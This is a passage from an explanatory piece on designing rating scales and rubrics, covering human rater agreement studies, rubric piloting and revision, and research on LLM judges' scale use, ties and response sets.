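LLM judges seem to be sensitive to labels too. *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (2024) compared the scores that the same models gave on different scales. Scores on a five-point numerical scale matched scores on a ten-point numerical scale better than they matched scores on a five-point scale with short labels such as "strongly agree". When the models scored the same thing five times, most were also less consistent with the labelled scale or a yes/no choice than with numbers. The labels expressed only degrees of agreement, so the result doesn't count against describing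 what earns each score. The *Salamandra Technical Report* mentions research suggesting that scores without descriptions may match human judgments better. Salamandra's developers wrote descriptions anyway because they wanted to know what each score meant.

People can interpret even familiar labels, such as words for probability, very differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65/35 in favor of an attack, while a reader at the State Department had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the text what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

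Kent proposed giving each phrase a numerical range, so that "probable" would mean 75%, give or take 12 points. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) later adopted a similar table, in which "very likely" means a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por tested such a table in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). People who read sentences from IPCC reports often gave estimates outside the official ranges, even with the table available, and their estimates tended towards the middle of the scale. Putting the numbers next to the phrase in the sentence brought the estimates closer to the intended meaning.

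Raters will have trouble telling "possible", "likely" and "probable" apart, and some may disagree about which of the last two means a higher probability. Options with numeric ranges, such as "unlikely (below 30%)", "uncertain (30–70%)" and "likely (above 70%)", leave less to interpretation. The ranges should appear on the form.

### Anchors that a second group has sorted

In *Retranslation of Expectations* (1963), Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall described a method they had developed for testing anchors before anyone uses them. Psychologists now call the result a behaviorally anchored rating scale. Smith and Kendall wanted head nurses to be able to rate the nurses on their wards without interpreting words like "conscientious".

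They began by asking groups of head nurses which qualities mattered in the job and what high, acceptable and low performance looked like for each. The head nurses then wrote down examples of actual behavior. Psychologists call such examples critical incidents, after a technique that John Flanagan described in 1954. For judgment about medication, one incident might be a nurse rechecking the chart when a patient questions the dose.

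Next, other head nurses sorted the incidents by quality without being told which quality each one was meant to illustrate. This step is the "retranslation" in the paper's title, named by analogy with translating a text into another language and back to check whether its meaning has changed. Smith and Kendall dropped incidents that these nurses didn't assign to their original quality. Later versions of the method often required a minimum share of the sorters, commonly between 50% and 80%, to choose the original quality.

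Judges then rated how good or bad the behavior in each remaining incident was. Smith and Kendall discarded the incidents on which the judges' ratings varied widely. They placed each of the others on a vertical scale at its average rating, to serve as an anchor. The anchors described what a nurse "could be expected" to do, so that a head nurse could use them without having seen that exact behavior.

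The procedure addresses several faults in the school's clarity scale. Sorting removes examples that mix two qualities, and the judges' ratings show whether two anchors belong at different levels. But the second check is only as strict as the limit on how much those ratings can vary. Many later scales accept a standard deviation of up to 1.5 on a seven-point scale. If two incidents have average ratings one point apart, and the ratings of each vary that much independently, a judge will put them in the right order only about 68% of the time.

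Smith and Kendall reported reliabilities above 0.97 for their scales. These figures measure how closely groups of judges agreed on where the anchors belonged, not whether two head nurses would agree when rating the same nurse.

In *Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* (1975), Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis reviewed studies of these scales and found no clear advantage over simpler formats in agreement between raters, leniency or the ability to keep different qualities apart. Frank Landy and James Farr concluded in *Performance Rating* (1980) that decades of research on formats had brought little improvement, and they called for a moratorium on it.

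One likely reason is that anchors help mainly with the last step of a rating, when the rater picks an option. A head nurse who saw little of a nurse's work, or who remembers one bad night, will still form an inaccurate impression. Matching behavior to an anchor is also difficult, because a nurse's behavior over a year may resemble none of the anchors, or may resemble one near the top and another near the bottom. Middling behavior is especially hard to capture because judges tend to agree less about it than about excellent or terrible incidents, which can leave few anchors in the middle of the scale.

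Some of the early promise may also have come from the care taken in developing the scales rather than from their format. Bernardin, Alvares and Cranny found in 1976 that a simpler format did at least as well when researchers developed it just as rigorously. This is a reason to keep the sorting step even in a scale without behavioral anchors. The school could remove the ratings from its sample essays, shuffle the essays and ask teachers who hadn't helped choose them to match each one to a rating option. If the teachers mix up the samples for some options, those options need new descriptions or samples.

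### Number ranges for LLM judges

An LLM judge that scores from 1 to 100 may not be able to distinguish 100 levels of quality. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) examined 64,000 scores that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave to summaries on this scale. The scores clustered at round numbers such as 70, 80 and 90, as people's scores do. Averaging ten scores for each summary increased the number of possible values from 100 to 991, but the average correlation with human ratings barely changed, from 0.383 to 0.379.

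In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues compared rating scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used each scale to rate 150 items drawn equally from six benchmarks. The students rated the items in separate sessions for each scale, about a week or more apart. The table gives the intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) between the students' and the models' average scores.

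| Benchmark | What raters judged | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six together | | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice | Decisions in moral dilemmas | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity of a text | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval | Quality of a summary | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | Truth of an answer | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
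| MT-Bench | Quality of a chatbot's answer | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Overall, agreement was best on the 0–5 scale and worst on 0–10, but it was highest on 0–100 for STS-B and on 0–10 for MT-Bench. The overall differences were small. The average gap between the students' and models' scores was 11.1% of the range on 0–5, 12.2% on 0–10 and 11.5% on 0–100. Agreement with the students varied far more between models, ranging from 0.596 for Mistral to 0.816 for GPT-4o on the 0–5 scale.

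Li and colleagues report no confidence intervals. A rough standard error for a correlation r between two sets of n scores is (1 − r²)/√(n − 1). That is about 0.02 for the overall figure on 0–5, so its lead of 0.013 over 0–100 could easily be chance. For MT-Bench, with 25 items, it is about 0.15, which is much larger than the differences between the ranges. (The comparisons are somewhat more precise than this suggests, because raters scored the same items on every range.)

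The drop in agreement on the 0–10 scale is larger, but about half of the students account for most of it. Among the six men, agreement with the models fell from 0.839 on 0–5 to 0.751 on 0–10, and their agreement with one another fell from 0.904 to 0.836. Among the six women, agreement with the models fell only from 0.831 to 0.805, and their agreement with one another didn't change. One or two men who used the 0–10 scale in an unusual way could have produced this pattern.

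The models' random variation also matters. Li and colleagues repeated the test with Llama and Gemini at four temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). The 0–10 scale came last in only five of the eight combinations of model and temperature, although Li and colleagues describe the order of the ranges as relatively stable. Gemini's agreement with the students on the 0–100 scale was 0.704 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.784 at a temperature of 1, a bigger difference than the overall gap between 0–5 and 0–10.

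The experiment also can't show how many options raters should have, because Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale. A rater who used half points on 0–5 had 11 options, as many as one who used whole numbers on 0–10. The scales differed in their range of numbers and in whatever habits raters associate with that range, such as remembering 7 out of 10 as a mediocre school mark.

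## Rating items for which more than one option is defensible

Even when the options are clear and distinct, some essays have more than one defensible rating. Suppose the school uses its finished criterion, which asks whether a pupil in the same year could follow the argument. One essay relies on a term from the history course, which only half the year takes. Anna and Ben both see that a history pupil would follow the argument and another pupil would not, and both think either verdict is defensible. The form has only two boxes, so Anna passes the essay and Ben fails it. They interpreted the essay and the criterion in the same way, and disagree only because they broke the tie differently.

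Items with more than one defensible rating may be common. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators answered several questions about each comment. They gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. They then corrected errors and marked cases in which they considered each other's answers equally correct. With the errors corrected and those cases counted as agreement, the figure rose to at least 72% for every question. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, and annotators may be generous when judging a colleague's answer. Still, many of the recorded disagreements were not conflicts of judgment.

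### A model of the tie-break

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, model how raters get from what they find reasonable to the one option they pick. They compare forced choices, which allow only one option, with response sets, which include every option that could reasonably apply. The model uses four quantities for each item:

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
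| --- | --- | --- |
| θ | Response-set distribution | The share of raters who, rating carefully, would accept only "yes", only "no", or both |
| E | Error matrix | The probability that a rater who would carefully mark one set actually marks another |
| F | Forced-choice matrix | The probability that a rater with a given response set picks each option when only one is allowed |
| O | Forced-choice distribution | The share of raters who give each answer |

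These combine as O = F(Eθ). Errors first turn the careful response sets into the ones raters actually have in mind, and the tie-break then reduces each of those sets to a single answer.

Suppose raters make no errors, so E changes nothing. For one item, 20% of raters accept only "yes", 20% accept only "no", and 60% accept both. If those who accept both answer "yes" 80% of the time, the share of "yes" answers is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68.

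An LLM judge has the same response sets over repeated runs. It accepts only "yes" in 20% of runs, only "no" in 20%, and both in 60%. When it accepts both, it answers "yes" only 10% of the time, so it answers "yes" in 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 26% of all runs. The majority answer is "yes" for people and "no" for the judge, although both interpret the item the same way. Anyone who compares majority answers will count this difference as an error by the judge.

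The tie-break also causes disagreement between people. Two randomly chosen people give different answers 44% of the time (2 × 0.68 × 0.32). In only 8% of all pairs (2 × 0.2 × 0.2) does one person accept only "yes" and the other only "no". In the remaining disagreements, which make up 36% of all pairs, at least one person would have accepted the other's answer.

The example can include errors through E. If a sixth of the torn people overlook the case for "no", the share who see only "yes" rises from 20% to 30%, and the share of "yes" answers rises to 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 70%.

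Guerdan and colleagues assume that F can vary between items but not between raters, and they acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. For example, Anna may give pupils the benefit of the doubt while Ben does not. The equation can still describe the two of them together if F is an average over raters, but an F estimated from lenient teachers will not fit strict ones.

### What forced choices hide

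If 68% of people answer "yes", it could be that 68% accept only "yes" and nobody is torn between the two answers, or that everyone is torn and 68% settle on "yes". Even if we knew that torn people say "yes" 80% of the time, the same result could mean that nobody is torn, or that 85% are torn and 15% accept only "no". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without errors, people's response sets (the options each person accepts) can be inferred from forced choices only if the task is "fully specified", which means that the form has a separate option for each possible response set.

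Collecting more forced choices therefore doesn't help, and neither does keeping the full split of answers (a "soft label") instead of only the majority answer. The next table adds a second judge that never finds more than one option defensible but answers "yes" in 68% of runs.

| | People | Judge that leans to "no" when torn | Judge that is never torn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept only "yes" | 20% | 20% | 68% |
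| Accept only "no" | 20% | 20% | 32% |
| Accept both | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Answer "yes" in a forced choice | 68% | 26% | 68% |
| Include "yes" in a response set | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| Include "no" in a response set | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| Same majority answer as people | | No | Yes |
| KL divergence on forced choices | | 0.39 | 0 |
| Squared error on response sets | | 0 | 0.24 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ hₖ ln(hₖ/jₖ), measures how far one distribution is from another. Here hₖ is the share of people's answers that go to option k, and jₖ is the share of the judge's answers that do. The squared error compares response sets instead. For each option, it takes the difference between the share of people's response sets that include the option and the share of the judge's that do, then adds up the squares of these differences. Both measures are 0 for a perfect match. The judge that never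 accepts both answers matches people's forced choices perfectly, even though most people would have accepted either answer.

(An appendix to the paper contains a similar example with an arithmetic slip that understates the point. The figures given for one judge imply a squared error of 0.17, not 0.01.)

### Choosing a judge on 11 tasks

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters when someone chooses a model as a judge. They gave nine commercial models 11 rating tasks. These included rating the toxicity of comments, rating the fluency and factual accuracy of summaries, and judging whether a statement follows from a text. Each model rated each item ten times as a forced choice and ten times as a response set.

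They then asked how well each judge would do in two uses. In content filtering, the judge should allow or suppress the same items as people would. In prevalence estimation, it should find the same share of items toxic, for example, as people would. Both uses need a threshold, τ. With τ = 0.3, a comment counts as toxic if at least 30% of response sets include "toxic". A cautious moderator can set τ low and a permissive one high, so the person using the ratings decides what happens to disputed items.

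Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. In an example from the documentation for their code, the best judge, o3-mini, ranked only fourth under the forced-choice method.

The models also differed greatly in how they chose when both options were defensible. Guerdan and colleagues measured this with β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative option would also accept the positive one. In the worked example, β is 0.12/0.32 ≈ 0.38 for people and 0.54/0.74 ≈ 0.73 for the judge that leans towards "no". In a version of the study with eight models, estimates of β for the fluency of summaries ranged from 0.10 to 0.53.

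The datasets contained people's forced choices but not their response sets, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets. They tried values of β for people over the range they had estimated for the models, and assumed that people who chose the positive option would accept no other. In the version with eight models, choosing a judge by KL divergence worked nearly as well as using response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. So how much the problem matters in practice depends on how often people would accept more than one option, which the experiment didn't measure.

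The 31% is also the largest loss, not a typical one. For the toxicity task, the researchers deliberately picked comments on which people had disagreed, so the losses there are probably larger than on an ordinary sample. They also define good performance by response sets, which gives measures based on response sets an advantage. If the school only wants to predict which verdict a teacher would enter on the form, forced-choice agreement is the right measure, even when the teacher has to break a tie between options.

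### Response sets and their costs

For a yes/no question, marking both answers may be easier than choosing one. With many options, raters have to consider each one separately, and the number of possible response sets grows quickly, from 3 with two options to 31 with five. For this reason, Guerdan and colleagues, who had only eight ratings per summary, reduced a five-point scale to two options. They also found that one to three ratings per item are too few to choose a judge reliably by any measure. An LLM judge can be asked for response sets instead of forced choices without extra calls.

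Response sets, in which raters mark every option that "could reasonably apply", bring back some of the vagueness that a good criterion removes, because raters have to decide what that phrase means. A timid or hurried rater might mark everything. Guerdan and colleagues reply that forcing a choice only hides the uncertainty, which is true, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether a rater marked several options because they all seemed defensible or to avoid the effort of choosing.

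Response sets can also omit raters' preferences. If every teacher considers both verdicts reasonable but "pass" slightly better, a forced choice shows unanimous support for "pass", while the response sets show equal support for both. The school could avoid this by asking teachers to mark every reasonable verdict and then circle the best one.

Asking both questions about a small sample can also help correct existing ratings. Guerdan and colleagues suggest about 100 paired ratings. In the worked example, about 32 of 100 people would answer "no", and 12 of those 32 would also accept "yes", a rate of 0.375. Applying that rate to all the "no" answers gives 0.68 + 0.375 × 0.32 = 80%, the correct share of people who accept "yes". The rate has a standard error of about 0.09, but because it applies only to the "no" answers, it adds less than three percentage points of error to the 80%. The method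 assumes that people who accept both answers choose between them in much the same way on every item.

If nobody can collect more ratings, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions of answers instead of majority answers. Their advice on how to do this is inconsistent. In the main text, they prefer the KL divergence with people's answers as the reference, but in an appendix they report that this version did poorly and the reverse did well. In the documentation, they recommend Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative.

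### "Maybe" and "tie"

When a form can't use response sets, it can offer a "maybe" option for items on which both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. The instructions must define "maybe" this way, or raters will also use it when they haven't understood the item. With this definition, adding "maybe" to a yes/no question makes the task fully specified. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, a judge chosen using one rating per item on a fully specified task did as well as a judge chosen using three ratings per item on one that wasn't fully specified.

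The school could also keep two options and tell raters how to break ties. This is how often two people would agree on the item in the worked example:

| Form | Yes | Maybe | No | Two people agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two options, no rule for ties | 68% | | 32% | 56% |
| Two options, "yes" if both are reasonable | 80% | | 20% | 68% |
| Three options, "maybe" if both are reasonable | 20% | 60% | 20% | 44% |

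People hold the same views in every row. The form with a "maybe" gives the most information and the lowest agreement, so a school that chose its form by percent agreement would reject the most informative one. The tie-break rule gives the highest agreement, but it hides a difference that may matter, as merging two options does. Such a rule is fine if the school has a reason for it, such as giving pupils the benefit of the doubt.

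In comparisons of two answers, the equivalent of "maybe" is "tie". People seem to use it sensibly. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models, rising to 21.1% for closely matched pairs. Dropping ties exaggerates the differences between models. If one model wins 45 comparisons, loses 35 and ties 20, its lead is 12.5 percentage points without the ties and 10 points if each tie counts as half a win for each model.

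LLM judges are less predictable. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of responses with the options "A", "B" and "tie", and it chose "tie" for only 3.9%. Yet when the judge scored responses separately from 0 to 100, 67% of pairs got identical scores, because it used only about 20 different numbers. A tie can mean that the judge found two answers equally good, or only that its scores were too coarse to separate them. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) distinguishes these cases by comparing judges with people. A judge's tie is well calibrated if people don't favor either answer, but it loses information if people agree on which is better.

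Ties also make published agreement figures hard to compare. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. Its automated judge agreed with people in 72.4% of the comparisons in which people chose a winner. When ties counted as a third answer, agreement was 51% to 53%, depending on how close two scores had to be to count as a tie, and kappa was 0.25 to 0.28. The 72.4% figure leaves out the comparisons in which people chose no winner, so it doesn't show whether the judge can recognize a close call.

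### Disagreement as information

Some researchers object to treating disagreement as a problem. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of detecting sexism in Arabic dialects, reviews earlier work on this idea. Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in an item rather than a rater's mistake. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people continued to disagree about whether one sentence follows from another even as the researchers collected more ratings, and that noise alone couldn't explain the disagreement. Plank calls this "human label variation" and points out that it affects how people collect data, train models and evaluate them. Basile and colleagues argued that evaluation should take disagreement into account instead of relying on one correct label.

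A majority vote discards information about how much raters disagreed. If 60% of readers find a post harmless and 40% find it degrading, the post gets the same "harmless" label as one that offends nobody. The loss is worse when the 40% are mostly the people the post is about. The "perspectivist" approach therefore keeps each person's ratings and trains or tests models on them. James recommends the more modest step of reporting the spread of the labels alongside the agreement coefficient.

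The opposing argument is that many ratings are used to make decisions, which require a single standard. A moderator has to remove a post or leave it up, and a pupil has to pass or fail. Two pupils who hand in equally clear essays can reasonably demand the same result, whichever teacher reads them. Rubric writers can also easily use respect for different perspectives to excuse a vague criterion. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) supports preserving disagreement that comes from the text, but treats gaps in the guidelines as design flaws that clearer instructions can fix.

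Much of this dispute goes away if collecting ratings and acting on them are treated as separate jobs. The school can record that most teachers accept both verdicts and still pass the essay under a published rule. If it records only the pass, it can't later recover which verdicts the teachers accepted. This is the best argument for response sets and thresholds, and it holds even for people who want a single standard.

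Using a distribution or a threshold still requires deciding whose ratings to collect. The distribution of opinions among five teachers doesn't show how opinions are distributed among parents, and a threshold of 30% gives a minority a veto only if the minority is on the panel. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of methods for modeling disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) note that most evaluations of fairness in this field remain descriptive rather than normative. Such evaluations can show that a model fits one group's ratings worse than another's, but they don't establish which differences are unjust.

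### Unclear instructions or different opinions

Researchers agree fairly well on why raters disagree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists flaws in the annotation design, ambiguity in the text, and differences in annotators' perspectives as causes. It is harder to tell from a set of ratings which of these caused the disagreement.

If raters rarely all disagree with one another, that is only weak evidence that their guidelines were clear. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), annotators tried out the guidelines on about 50 items, and the researchers fixed the gaps this exposed before five people rated each remaining item. All five gave different labels on only about 1% of items. The researchers infer that unclear guidelines were not the main cause of the remaining disagreement, because they would have produced far more random divergence. But a criterion with two readings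 splits raters into two groups, so it would not lead all five to choose different labels. And if there are five equally likely labels, even people who answer at random will all differ on only 3.8% of items (5!/5⁵). The fact that the guidelines were fixed first is better evidence that the remaining disagreement was real.

Collecting more ratings averages out chance variation, but raters will still disagree if the instructions are ambiguous.

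When teachers split into the same two groups on essay after essay, they are not just breaking ties at random. The groups may hold different views about good writing, or they may read "clarity" differently. Either would produce the same pattern, so the school has to ask the teachers what they took the word to mean.

A more direct test is to give a randomly chosen half of the raters a clarified instruction and have everyone rate the same items. If agreement doesn't improve, the clarification missed the cause of the disagreement, or the cause lies in the items or the raters. If agreement does improve, the original instruction left room for more than one answer, but this doesn't prove that the raters were merely confused before. The detailed guidelines in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues told raters which belief to apply, and nothing suggests that the raters changed their own beliefs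 about hate speech.

The school could distinguish these cases by asking teachers first whether an essay meets the written criterion, and then whether they personally consider it clear. If teachers agree on the first question and differ on the second, the instruction works and they have different opinions. If they differ on the first, the next step depends on their response sets, meaning the verdicts each would accept. Teachers who accept both verdicts need a "maybe" option or a rule for ties. If each teacher accepts only their own verdict, they probably read the criterion differently, or one of them has made a mistake about the essay.

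## Piloting an instrument and training its raters

The school can look for these problems by having a few teachers try the rubric on a small set of essays before any pupil's result depends on it. Such a pilot is good at showing which criteria raters disagree on, but much worse at proving that a revision solved the problem, because the raters, the essays and the wording usually all change between rounds.

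### From first draft to retest

A pilot can run as follows:

1. A few teachers who didn't write the rubric each rate an essay while thinking aloud, and someone notes where they hesitate or misread.
2. At least two other teachers rate the same set of essays without talking to each other.
3. The school calculates agreement separately for each criterion and tabulates which options the teachers confused.
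4. The teachers discuss the essays that divided them. Each says what they took the criterion to mean and what in the essay led to the rating.
5. The school revises the criterion, the options or the instructions, and writes down what it changed.
6. New teachers rate new essays with the revised rubric.

The retest needs new essays, because teachers remember their decisions about the old ones, and new teachers, because those who joined the discussion know things that may not be in the rubric. In its guide to rubrics, HEQCO (2020), Ontario's council on the quality of higher education, recommends testing repeatedly with experts and everyday users before calculating reliability.

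Good questions help when raters think aloud during a pilot. Koriakin, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Development of a Comprehensive Tool for School Health Policy Evaluation*, had two policy experts read each criterion aloud and discuss how they would respond to it. For some criteria, the interviewer also asked them to explain in their own words what the question meant. The biggest problem was that users didn't know which documents to rate, and rewording a single criterion would not have fixed that. Senju, Mukaino and colleagues (2021), in *Development of a clinical tool for rating the body function categories*, asked hospital staff why they had not chosen the next option up or down, which is a direct way to find a vague cut-off.

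### Choosing the pilot sample

The pilot needs essays for every rating option. If nearly all the essays are good, the pilot can't show whether teachers can tell a 1 from a 2, and kappa may be low even if they can. A random sample gives the most realistic estimate of agreement. The school can add essays of the rarer kinds, as long as it reports their results separately.

Some researchers write the items themselves to get the range they need. Turner-Stokes, Fadyl and colleagues (2013), in *The Work-ability Support Scale*, wrote 196 vignettes about imaginary patients to cover the range of ratings, making some harder to rate than others. Each vignette described one aspect of a patient's work in 50–100 words. Their earlier case histories were 800–1,500 words long, so raters could disagree because they had picked out different facts. Vignettes mostly remove that source of disagreement, so they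 are better for testing the wording than for predicting agreement in practice.

Turner-Stokes and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that kappa requires 2K² items for a scale with K options. That is 18 items for three options, 50 for five and 98 for seven. Senju and colleagues calculated that 36 patients would be enough for a five-option scale, but they were aiming for a kappa of only 0.3 or more.

A pilot of 50 essays can reveal a terrible criterion, but confirming that a revision modestly improved agreement takes many more. Suppose two teachers agree on 75% of essays before a revision and 85% after it. With 50 new essays in each round, the difference of 10 percentage points has a standard error of about 8 points. The school would need about 250 essays per round for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

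### Changing the instructions, the wording or the options

Koriakin and colleagues developed WellSAT WSCC, a tool for rating how well American school districts' written policies support pupils' health. A policy gets a 0 on a criterion if it doesn't mention the topic, a 1 if it recommends action ("should") and a 2 if it requires action ("must"). Research assistants rated the policies of 30 Connecticut districts, and colleagues independently rated six of the same districts. Koriakin and colleagues then clarified the wording and added examples, concentrating on the three domains with less than 70% agreement. They tested the new version on six other districts.

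| Domain | Agreement before revision | Agreement after revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioral Supports | 61.9% | 88.1% |
| Health Services | 65.3% | 86.4% |
| Community Involvement | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Family Engagement | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| Full scale | 76.2% | 85.5% |

The fall in agreement on Family Engagement could easily be random variation. The percentages fit 38 matches out of 48 before the revision and 41 out of 54 after it, so the domain also seems to have gained a criterion. None of the figures are adjusted for chance agreement.

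*MAPPinfo*, a checklist for rating health information such as websites about contraception, shows more clearly which kinds of change preceded which gains. Kasper, Lühnen and colleagues (2023), in *MAPPinfo*, ran three pretests, each with two new student raters. They measured agreement with T, a version of kappa that sets chance agreement by assumption instead of estimating it from the ratings. After the first test, they revised the six criteria below 0.40 and one other, and they kept retesting until every criterion had reached 0.40. These are the criteria they revised:

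| Criterion | First test | Change | Second test | Change | Third test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defines its target group | 0.36 | Answer format | 0.36 | Wording and answer format | 0.52 |
| States its goal | 0.33 | Manual | 0.17 | Wording | 0.65 |
| Explains the options | 0.17 | Manual | 0.17 | Manual | 0.56 |
| Explains the health problem | 0.27 | Manual | 0.36 | None | 0.76 |
| Names its authors | 0.34 | Manual | 0.71 | | |
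| Uses neutral language | 0.20 | Answer format | 0.64 | | |
| Avoids narratives | 0.80 | Manual | 0.92 | | |

No type of change worked reliably. After Kasper and colleagues clarified the manual, agreement rose sharply on authorship but fell on the goal. Agreement on the goal improved only after they rewrote the criterion itself, possibly because raters always see the criterion but may not look up the manual.

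Changing the answer format usually meant cutting three options to two. For neutral language, this raised percent agreement from 47% to 82%, and T, which corrects for chance agreement, also rose. For the target group, T stayed at 0.36. Most of the published T values fit the assumption that each option is equally likely by chance. Under that assumption, percent agreement on the target group must have risen from 57% to 68%. (The paper's table gives 32%, which seems to be the share of disagreements.) That entire rise came from raters agreeing by chance more often when they had fewer options.

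The Work-ability Support Scale is another instrument whose developers reduced the number of options. It rates how well someone with a new disability can do their job, and part of it covers contextual factors such as family support. Five occupational therapists rated 30 case histories after four hours of training, and Fleiss' kappa for the five contextual criteria was only 0.25–0.39. Turner-Stokes and colleagues replaced these with seven criteria that were more specific. Kappa rose to 0.41–0.77, with most of the criteria in the range usually called "moderate". They then expanded the list to 12 criteria and cut the rating options from five to three: a positive, neutral or negative effect on returning to work.

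The next test gave no evidence that this improved agreement overall. Average kappa was 0.53 for the 12 criteria, compared with 0.56 for the seven, though the comparison is rough because the later test used different therapists and only seven vignettes per criterion. The test did reveal a problem with the criterion for legal issues, which had previously been combined with financial factors. The combined criterion had a kappa of 0.64. After the split, kappa was 0.63 for financial disincentives and 0.07 for legal issues. Therapists agreed that an ongoing compensation claim counted against returning to work, but when there was no claim, some chose "neutral" and others "positive".

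When the therapists rated the same vignettes a month later, their ratings of legal issues agreed much better with their own earlier ratings (a weighted kappa of 0.54) than different therapists' ratings had agreed with each other (0.11). Much of the disagreement therefore came from stable differences in how they used the options, not from carelessness. Under the manual's current rule, raters choose "neutral" unless a factor has a clear effect. Turner-Stokes and colleagues did not retest this rule, and recommend using the contextual criteria as a checklist for planning care instead of as part of the measurement.

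### A guide that helped with seven criteria out of nine

Senju and colleagues kept all the rating options and described them better. They wrote a Japanese guide to part of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (ICF). Raters score problems with nine body functions from 0 (no problem) to 4 (complete problem). The first version listed aspects to consider, such as the extent and frequency of a problem, and gave an example of a complete problem. It didn't describe the levels in between, and raters had trouble telling mild problems from moderate ones.

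The revised guide defined a mild problem as one that doesn't affect daily activities, a moderate problem as less than half as bad as a complete one, and a severe problem as at least half as bad. It also told raters to count an inability to express emotions as an emotional problem and to consider how many parts of the body hurt.

| Body function | Weighted kappa, first version | Weighted kappa, revised version |
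| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotions | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Pain | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Energy and drive | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Muscle power | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Joint mobility | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Exercise tolerance | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Sleep | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Urination | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Sexual functions | 0.80 | 0.53 |

The drop for sexual functions may well be chance, because the first test had usable ratings for only 19 patients. The drop for urination is less likely to be chance, because the confidence intervals don't overlap (0.83–1.01 and 0.62–0.81). The new definition of "mild" may have contributed. It came from interviews in which raters said they had used it for five of the nine functions, and agreement rose on all five. Senju and colleagues then applied it to all nine functions, and the two that got worse were among the other four. But the raters had also changed. Two of the four in the first test had helped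 develop the guide, and nobody in the second test had.

The definition may also have changed what the ratings measure. The ICF treats body functions and daily activities as separate things to rate. Senju and colleagues acknowledge that using one to define the other may be controversial.

### What else changed between rounds

None of these studies had a control group that rated the new items with the old wording, so the best comparison is with criteria that the developers didn't change. In the MAPPinfo pretests, agreement on the criterion about explaining the health problem rose from 0.36 to 0.76 without any revision, about as much as any revised criterion gained. The raters were new, and they had only four criteria to rate instead of 19. Between the first two tests, T for the 12 unrevised criteria changed by between −0.20 and +0.12, so replacing two student raters with two others can change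 T by 0.2.

Developers also tend to revise the criteria that did worst. A criterion that did badly in a pilot partly through bad luck will usually do better next time even without revision, an effect called regression to the mean. In WellSAT WSCC, the three weakest domains gained an average of 21 percentage points, while the other six gained 2.5. If the three had only returned to the average for the full scale, they would have gained about 12. Something besides luck probably helped them, perhaps the revision or the extra attention that raters then paid to these domains.

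Practice may also explain part of the gain if the same people rate in both rounds. *Rater training*, an experiment with a more rigorous control group than earlier studies had, found that repeated practice at rating improves accuracy.

Retesting only the criteria that failed creates another bias. If a poor criterion has a 30% chance of passing any one test, it has a 66% chance of passing within three attempts (1 − 0.7³). The average T of 0.79 reported for MAPPinfo combines results from the second and third tests in this way. The school can avoid this bias by testing the whole final rubric once more, with new teachers and essays, and reporting the result whatever it is. To find out whether the wording made the difference, it would have to assign the old and new versions at random, as in the controlled tests of rubric edits for LLM judges.

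### Untrained raters with a rubric

A rubric that works for its developers may not help people who have never practiced using it. In *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) wrote two essays about globalization for an experiment with education and business students. One essay was elegant but didn't properly answer the question and cited no sources. The other answered every part of the question and cited sources, but contained 20 language errors. Each student graded one of the essays out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one.

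Grades for the same essay varied more when raters used the rubric. The standard deviation rose from 10–13 points to 14–15 in all four groups. Raters gave the elegant essay an average of 8.65 out of 15 for citations, although it cited nothing. They also gave it higher marks for content than they gave the essay that answered the question.

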